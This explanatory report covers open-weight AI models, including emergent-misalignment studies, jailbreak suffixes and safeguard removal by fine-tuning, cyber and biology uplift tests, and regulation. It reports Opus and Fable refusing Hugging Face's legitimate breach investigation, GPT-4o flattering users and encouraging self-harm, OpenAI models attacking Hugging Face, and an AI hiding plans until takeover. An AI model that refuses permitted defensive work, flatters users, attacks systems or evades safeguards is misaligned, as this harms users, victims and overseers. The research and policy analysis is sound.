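GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so in both runs. The effect tended to be larger in bigger models, with a correlation of 0.67. That figure relies on an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size.

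The open-weight models also let researchers study when the problem starts. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that the models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In the seven runs with a significant effect, the models had learned on average 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. A developer could therefore avoid much of the problem by stopping early, but prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour still made the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behave much like the fully trained version.

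The researchers had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they could only change a training setting and compare the finished models. The setting was the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Cutting it to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill. This result is useful for OpenAI's customers, but it doesn't show when the misalignment appeared during training.

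Researchers with the weights can also look inside a model for the cause of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from these recordings how well aligned the models' answers would be after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity in similar ways on the training examples and the unrelated test questions, which may help explain why the bad behaviour spreads.

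### Testing a fixed copy

Researchers can test a closed model by prompting it, but others can check the results only if the model and the test both stay the same. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, which is free software, keeps the test the same by running models through hundreds of benchmarks with set questions, prompt wording and scoring rules. If a group publishes its settings, others can run the identical test on the same model or a new one.

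For many multiple-choice tests, the harness doesn't ask the model to write an answer. It calculates how probable the model finds each option, one token at a time, and adds up the logarithms:

score of an option = Σ log P(next token | question and the option's earlier tokens)

A multiple-choice test can score each option by the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, and count the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. This works even for base models that can't follow instructions. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities for any text they choose, but many commercial chat services don't provide them. Researchers testing those services have to grade written answers instead, which may give a different test result.

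A closed model's developer decides whether it stays unchanged. Miller and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT's mathematical ability in which the researchers had to use the public website, where OpenAI didn't say exactly which version was answering. Versions with a date in their name solve that problem until the company retires them. OpenAI scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its release.

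The GPT-4o version that Schreiber and Goldstein used will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned copy of it. OpenAI stopped new customers from fine-tuning models through its self-serve platform in May 2026, and existing customers will lose the option on 6 January. OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Without such an arrangement, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the best-known demonstration of emergent misalignment on the model where it was found. Researchers will still be able to repeat the experiments on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

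Even so, a study of open-weight models can depend on closed ones. Schreiber and Goldstein used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score answers and checked a sample of its scores against GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI will also retire on 14 January. The two models' scores agreed only moderately, at 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another team could rescore the saved answers with a different model, but some results might change. Researchers can avoid this by scoring with an open-weight model and publishing its exact version.

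### Whether the findings hold for frontier models

The most serious objection to this research is that researchers may be studying the wrong models. Most of the models in CSET's sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the most capable models have mainly been closed since GPT-2. If dangerous behaviour appears only in larger or more heavily trained systems, researchers who study small models could miss it. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration expected open weights to help safety research, and said some of that research might apply to AI models in general. But its *Competition, Innovation, and Research* also warned that a lack of computing power and training data could limit the benefit.

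Research on emergent misalignment supports the objection. A team that fine-tuned only models below 200 billion parameters on insecure code would have found no consistent effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger models were slightly less misaligned. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but anyone who extrapolated from it would have expected the opposite of what happened in DeepSeek-V3.1. The rhyme and arithmetic tests that failed on Qwen may be another example, if they failed because Qwen is less capable.

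However, open-weight models can be large. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a stronger effect than any other open-weight model in the study. Nanda's team also built a rough Jacobian lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Independent groups can partly answer the objection by testing the largest open-weight models they can afford.

Emergent misalignment depends on the training data as well as the model's size. Qwen3-32B showed none after training on insecure code, but it gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, in a study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all four of the models Tice and colleagues pretrained on different text about AI became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, although these models have only 6.9 billion parameters.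 The 200-billion-parameter threshold therefore seems to apply to insecure code, not to emergent misalignment in general.

Some findings from open models have clearly carried over to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a small open model, to find strings of nonsense that made it answer harmful requests. Many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT, though rarely on Claude. CSET's review includes a study in which a few harmful training examples weakened the refusals of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A less practical example comes from interpretability, where work on GPT-2 and Pythia had suggested that models store a summary of a sentence at its punctuation marks. Nanda notes that the Jacobian lens showed something similar in Claude, which recorded the grief expressed in a sentence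 at the full stop.

Methods may carry over to other models more reliably than results. Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens, which an independent researcher first demonstrated on GPT-2. They also compare it with the tuned lens, which researchers including EleutherAI's Stella Biderman developed in 2023.

These examples can't show how often findings carry over to closed models. Researchers are more likely to publish a result that works on a famous closed model than one that doesn't, and nobody outside the company can test most findings about internal activity on such a model. Details such as rates and size thresholds look especially unreliable, since they changed even between open-weight models. It is more useful to learn that a certain failure or attack is possible, because developers can then look for it in their own systems.

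When a model's weights are closed, only the developer can study its internals or let others do so. Nanda wants to build a Jacobian lens for Gemini and use it in safety audits, which he can do because he works at Google. An independent researcher with the same idea would need Google's permission.

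## How much open release adds to misuse risk

Both outside researchers and criminals can change an open-weight model however they like. The added danger depends on what criminals could do without the model. The evidence on this is fairly good for cyberattacks but more limited for biology. It doesn't settle whether open models help attackers more than defenders, a question the AI industry argued about publicly in July 2026.

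### Marginal risk and the baseline

The marginal risk of a release is the harm to expect if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm to expect if it doesn't:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term, the baseline, covers everything attackers could use without the release, including search engines, closed models, older open models and any similar model another developer is about to release.

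The choice of baseline can completely change the estimate of how much risk open release adds. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights later that month. Before it did, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average.

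| What the attacker has without Kimi K3 | Average step reached | What Kimi K3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A search engine and no hacking skill | Not tested, probably close to 0 | Up to 17 steps |
| GLM 5.2, already public | 11 | 6 steps |
| A public model equal to Kimi K3 (hypothetical) | 17 | Nothing |
| The best US closed models, safeguards off | 28.5 | Nothing |

The last row is a poor guide to what attackers can get in practice. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A weaker open model that complies may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed model that refuses. How much more useful depends on how often criminals get past the closed model's safeguards, which these tests didn't measure.

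The number of steps completed in a simulation is also only a rough measure of harm, which depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

The risk a release adds also depends on how soon another developer would publish an equal model. If that would happen four months later, the early release mostly brings the harm forward by four months. But if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody counted. That comparison may be reasonable for a developer deciding about a single model, but a government writing a rule for all open models has to ask what attackers could do if none of them were released.

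### What developers give up when they publish weights

A developer that finds a problem in a closed model can fix it or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If it took down its own copy, the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

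Developers also can't see how people use an open model. A company that runs its own service can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this for a model that people run on their own computers. As a result, researchers struggle to measure how much harm open models cause, and the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that they cause little.

Finally, users can remove an open model's safeguards. Many closed services use separate filters to block harmful requests and answers, but anyone running an open model can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can undo them with further training. A test by the Financial Times in May 2026 also showed that people can remove open models' safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

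Closed models are vulnerable too. People trick them with carefully written prompts, and researchers have broken some models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. But developers can respond to such attacks by changing their filters or closing the service.

### Cyberattacks

AISI estimates how far open models trail closed ones by matching each open model with a closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of 4 to 7 months for Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

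The models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The easiest needed some technical background and the hardest about ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The models also made ten attempts at The Last Ones.

| Open model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
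| GLM 5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range leaves out DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for hacking. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them, and because a model may get stuck for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

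The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for DeepSeek's lower ability. Safeguards did little to stop the attempts. DeepSeek refused a few tasks, but not consistently.

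Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM 5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, put the model six to seven months behind closed models on an index of cyber ability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put the gap at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Neither estimate is evidence that the gap has closed much further since July.

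The gap between open and closed models appears smaller on single tasks than on long attacks. The Straits Times reports that GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos. In tests by the security company Irregular, however, GLM 5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks, each at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. AISI's results for GLM 5.2 show the same pattern. Open models may therefore be able to help with parts of an attack that a skilled hacker has planned before they can carry out a whole attack for someone with no skill.

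Kimi K3 shows that this second group can't be ruled out. It finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone gave it a way into the network. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, and its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find.

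Closed models have improved since then. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model could match this by the middle of 2027. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. It warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. The length of the gap is also a poor guide to how much damage attackers would do afterwards, because that depends on how many organisations used the time to prepare.

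### Biology

A novice who wants to make a biological weapon needs practical skill as well as information, so tests of what a model knows can overstate the danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improved the practical performance of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

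Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average in the other tasks, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

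Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit therefore seems likely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

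This trial uses a search engine as its baseline, and a model should add the most in that comparison. The participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the result is a reasonable guide to open models of the same ability. Such open models probably exist by now, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones overall.

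The trial is a worse guide to the best models of 2026, or to what trained biologists could do with them. AISI reported that models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, written protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. The novices in the trial often couldn't use this knowledge, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In one of the core tasks, the models frequently gave novices wrong answers, which beginners have trouble recognizing. An expert could spot more of the mistakes and ask better questions.

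The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies, helped fund the work and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design.

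Anthropic has been cautious with its 2026 models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander takes how readily Claude Fable refuses biology questions as a sign of how worried the company is, though he says the model now handles them slightly more gracefully. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July post for the company that sufficiently capable models might let someone quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials. These precautions and predictions explain Anthropic's policy, but they don't measure how much a 2026 model would help a novice in a laboratory.

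### Hazards in the datasets

Training data can be dangerous to publish even without a model. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to captioned web images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 1,000 of the links led to confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 published a version without 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, but people who had downloaded the original still had those links.

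The Stanford researchers could find the images because LAION had published its list. A company with a secret image collection may have the same problem, but outsiders cannot check.

Open weights have worsened the problem of synthetic child sexual abuse images. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making them, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. A company that runs a closed image generator can block requests for such images and report the users responsible. The evidence of this misuse comes from real cases as well as tests.

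The concern with biological data is that a specialised model could learn from it how to make a virus more dangerous. Some biosecurity researchers propose access tiers. Most data would stay open, but scientists would have to show who they are and why they need the data before they could use the small part that carries the most risk, such as measurements of how particular mutations help a virus spread.

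Access tiers work best for data that nobody has published yet, since nobody can recall copies of an open dataset. But they make it harder for outsiders to check a model trained on the restricted part. Deep Ignorance accepted a similar drawback when it withheld its dataset of filtered biology text.

### The July 2026 dispute over defence

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models when it appeared in July 2026, and reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the signatories.

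Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Open Athena. Most of the others are companies that build, host or sell products around AI models.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a signed statement, accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because people can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure affects everyone. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. The signatories also expect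 more people to find and fix weaknesses when anyone can examine a model, as happened with open-source software.

Dangerous abilities in open-weight models are harder to fix after release than flaws in open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix, and users install it to protect themselves. An attacker with an open model has no reason to install a safer version. Open weights can help defenders find flaws in other software so that its makers can fix them, but releasing a safer model doesn't remove a dangerous ability from existing copies of the old one.

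Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do while keeping the weights secret. To prevent this, he wants tighter controls on advanced chips and action against large-scale distillation, in which one developer trains its model on another's outputs.

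He disagreed with the signatories about defence because he fears that in biology an attacker could act quickly, while defenders would need years to make and distribute vaccines or treatments. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to show whether open models pose a greater risk. He thinks the testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

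Testing before release makes particular sense for open weights because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. A test can show how much the model helps someone plan an attack, but that is only part of the question Amodei raises. Even after thorough tests, officials would have to judge how well society could defend itself, including how fast a country could produce a vaccine and whether hospitals and small companies would install security updates in time.

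Amodei also doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. Alexander notices this gap and writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He thinks Anthropic's support for models without dangerous capabilities invites "the obvious conclusion" about models that have them.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. These financial interests are a reason to check either side's claims against independent evidence. AISI's tests are more useful for that than the letter or Amodei's reply, neither of which presents new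 measurements.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of an open model helping defenders comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an automated attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI tools helped it notice the attack. The company then needed a model to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what had happened.

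Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data in-house.

Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attack had come from OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

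The case supports the signatories on two points. Safeguards on closed models can block legitimate defenders from using them at a bad moment, and keeping weights private did not prevent OpenAI's models from attacking another company. A ban on open weights would not have stopped this attack and would have made the investigation harder.

The Hugging Face case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. GLM 5.2 was useful because it would work with attack code, which also makes it useful to criminals. Hugging Face could also have used a closed model if Anthropic had relaxed the safeguards for a verified investigator, although it would have had to send its sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, also has more hardware and expertise than most attack victims.

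The case also can't settle Amodei's argument about biology. Hugging Face closed the security hole and replaced its credentials soon after the attack, but a country can't immunize its population against a new virus in a few days. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

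### Waiting for a warning

Alexander is neutral about open weights, although some supporters of open models suspect AI safety advocates like him of wanting a ban. He writes that most safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. He doubts that open weights will last but opposes spending political effort on restricting them now.

He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after one, so campaigners should push for early action only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks waiting would be too late with a superintelligent AI that hides its plans until it can take over, but not with crime that uses open models. In his view, hackers might cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

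He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most past attackers were incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects even a couple of deaths from an AI-assisted attack to lead to a ban. He admits attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that no small attack precedes a large one. He still thinks a warning is more likely, because AI should also make attacks more frequent and hacking alone may alarm governments enough to act.

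He doesn't address the fact that nobody can undo a release. A government that panics after a first attack can forbid new releases, but the model used in that attack will still be on thousands of computers. Waiting works only if the models already released by then cannot do something much worse. This seems plausible for hacking, where defenders can keep improving their systems. It is riskier to assume in biology, where one successful attack could do enormous damage.

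Alexander also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead of open ones, so that people get warning of dangerous open models and can use the closed ones to prepare. AISI's figures roughly support that estimate. Whether six months is enough depends on the threat, and by Amodei's account it would be far too short for a new pandemic.

### Technical ways to reduce the risk

Developers may be able to make open models safer before they publish them, although this research is at an early stage. Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems in five areas:

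- **Training data:** removing dangerous material so that the model never learns it. This has worked for some biology, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Researchers don't know whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.
- **Resistance to tampering:** training the model so that harmful fine-tuning takes more time and data. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make it expensive.
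- **Testing after tampering:** measuring what the model can do once someone has tried to remove its safeguards, since attackers will use that version.
- **Staged release:** giving a limited group access first, so that the developer can find unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.
- **Tracing:** working out which models people have built from a released one, and how they use them.

The first two could directly lower the risk of a release. The others would mostly give developers and governments better information, which matters because little is known about how people use open models. Several problems concern side effects and scale. For example, a filter that works on English text may miss the same facts in other languages, and a model may piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that passed the filter.

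Casper and colleagues want developers to publish their methods and test results as well as their weights, because developers say so little about their filtering that researchers can't easily tell why one filter worked and another failed.

GLM 5.3 shows that safeguards on open models still need much improvement. Z.ai took two extra weeks to strengthen its controls, but the published model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, and Anthropic found that simple techniques could bypass its safeguards.

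## Which restrictions on open models exist or are proposed

Developers can't yet make an open-weight model reliably safe before they publish it, so governments have turned to legal controls. By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned publishing weights. Their rules and proposals mostly cover testing before release, liability for harm, a model's country of origin, government purchasing, exports and distillation.

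Some of these rules would stop researchers from getting a model at all. Others would only stop them from using it in government work, or would impose so many requirements on the developer that it would keep its next model closed.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Research exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Open and closed, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models built only for scientific research |
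| California's SB 53 | In force | Open and closed, above 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1532 | In force | DeepSeek and other Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean AI, in Pentagon work | Case-by-case waivers |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary | Leaves out open-weight models | Not needed |
| Entity List plan for DeepSeek | Approved by officials, on hold as of June | Restricts sales to the company, not use of its models | Not needed |
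| No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142) | Introduced in 2025 | Foreign adversaries' AI in federal agencies | Yes |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Approved by a House committee in April | Penalises firms that copy closed US models | Distillation the owner has approved |
| Senate defence bill for fiscal 2027, section 1651 | Final bill still in negotiation on 4 December | Appears to revise section 1532 | Depends on the final text |
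| China's draft export controls | Consultation closed on 15 November | 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | None reported, but fast clearance promised for open-source technology |

Any US bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two Republicans wrote H.R. 8283, so a new version would need Democratic support.

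### Publishing weights and liability for copies

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks became serious enough.

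California's legislature went much further that summer with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down every copy under their control. The state could have sued a developer that broke these rules.

The shutdown duty didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, but the duty of care did cover modified copies. If a criminal had cheaply fine-tuned a covered model to remove its safeguards, the original developer might have been held responsible for the harm. Responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if it cost over $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a scale few academic projects come near.

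Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 applies to both open and closed models, and developers that meet its requirements can still publish their models' weights.

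In July 2026 two members of Congress revived the idea of a shutdown duty. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require large companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their most powerful systems. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. Olmo 3's final training run cost $2.75 million, far below the computing threshold.

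If lawmakers applied the duty to downloaded copies, a covered company could comply only by keeping its weights private. A research exemption wouldn't help much, because researchers would have nothing to download. Even without a ban, liability could lead developers to keep their weights private if they decide that the risk of being sued over other people's modifications outweighs the benefit of releasing a model.

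### What the compute thresholds catch

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip both kinds of documentation if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they publish the model's weights and basic information about its design and use. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

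Developers lose this exemption if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although a developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can classify smaller models as posing systemic risk. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

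The standard formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives a rough idea of who crosses this line. For the larger Comma model, the calculation is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The EU threshold is about 119 times higher. The other figures in the table come from the same formula, except those for Llama, which Meta published, and Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B use only 37 billion and 22 billion of their parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only those.

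| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comma 2T | 8.4 × 10²² | 119 times below |
| Olmo 3 32B | About 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | About 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times below |
| Qwen3-235B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 times below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 times above |
| Grok 4 (closed) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times above |

Groups like EleutherAI and Ai2 are therefore unlikely to cross the threshold with their own models. Even the basic duties may not apply to Comma, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model.

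Fine-tuning doesn't usually create new duties either. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold would be about 40 times the compute used for Comma 2T.

The thresholds can still cover the larger models these groups study, such as Llama 3.1 405B, but they have covered fewer than one might expect. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the only open-weight models that became misaligned in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, are below the EU threshold. Because that threshold is fixed and training runs keep growing, more of the open models that researchers want will probably exceed it. Developers can still legally publish models above the threshold, so researchers lose access only if a developer withholds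 the weights to avoid the extra duties.

The Act also exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. This exemption may not cover a model published under an open licence, because anyone can then use the model for any purpose.

### Bans by country of origin

In the United States, the most direct threat to researchers' access is a ban on Chinese models. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China. In July 2026, as companies signed the open letter against restrictions, the White House favoured narrower bans on particular Chinese models for national security reasons, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese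 models, although OpenAI signed the letter and Amodei denied having sought a ban.

How a ban would affect researchers depends on whether it covers downloading a model, running it or selling a service based on it. If it covered only commercial services, a university could still study the model on its own machines. A ban on downloading or running the model would prevent that study unless the law exempted research.

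A download ban might also fail in court. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said it could violate the First Amendment's protection of speech because the models are freely available online, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, instead suggested publishing what officials learn about the risks of Chinese AI and discouraging government suppliers from using it.

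Lawmakers would also have to decide when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a version hosted in Europe. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi.

How a ban defines a derived model also matters for research. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen is clearly derived from a Chinese model, but Olmo 3 is harder to classify because its training data includes maths pages that Qwen3 rewrote. A ban on copies with modified weights would not cover Olmo 3, but a ban on anything trained with a Chinese model's output could. A ban meant to block Chinese models could then restrict one of the few fully open American alternatives.

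Supporters of restrictions worry that Chinese models will become the default foundation for other companies' products and bring Chinese censorship and weak safeguards with them. The Atlantic Council article acknowledges some concerns about China, but argues that governments should punish harmful conduct through targeted enforcement rather than impose a general ban on code, and that start-ups and scientists depend on these models.

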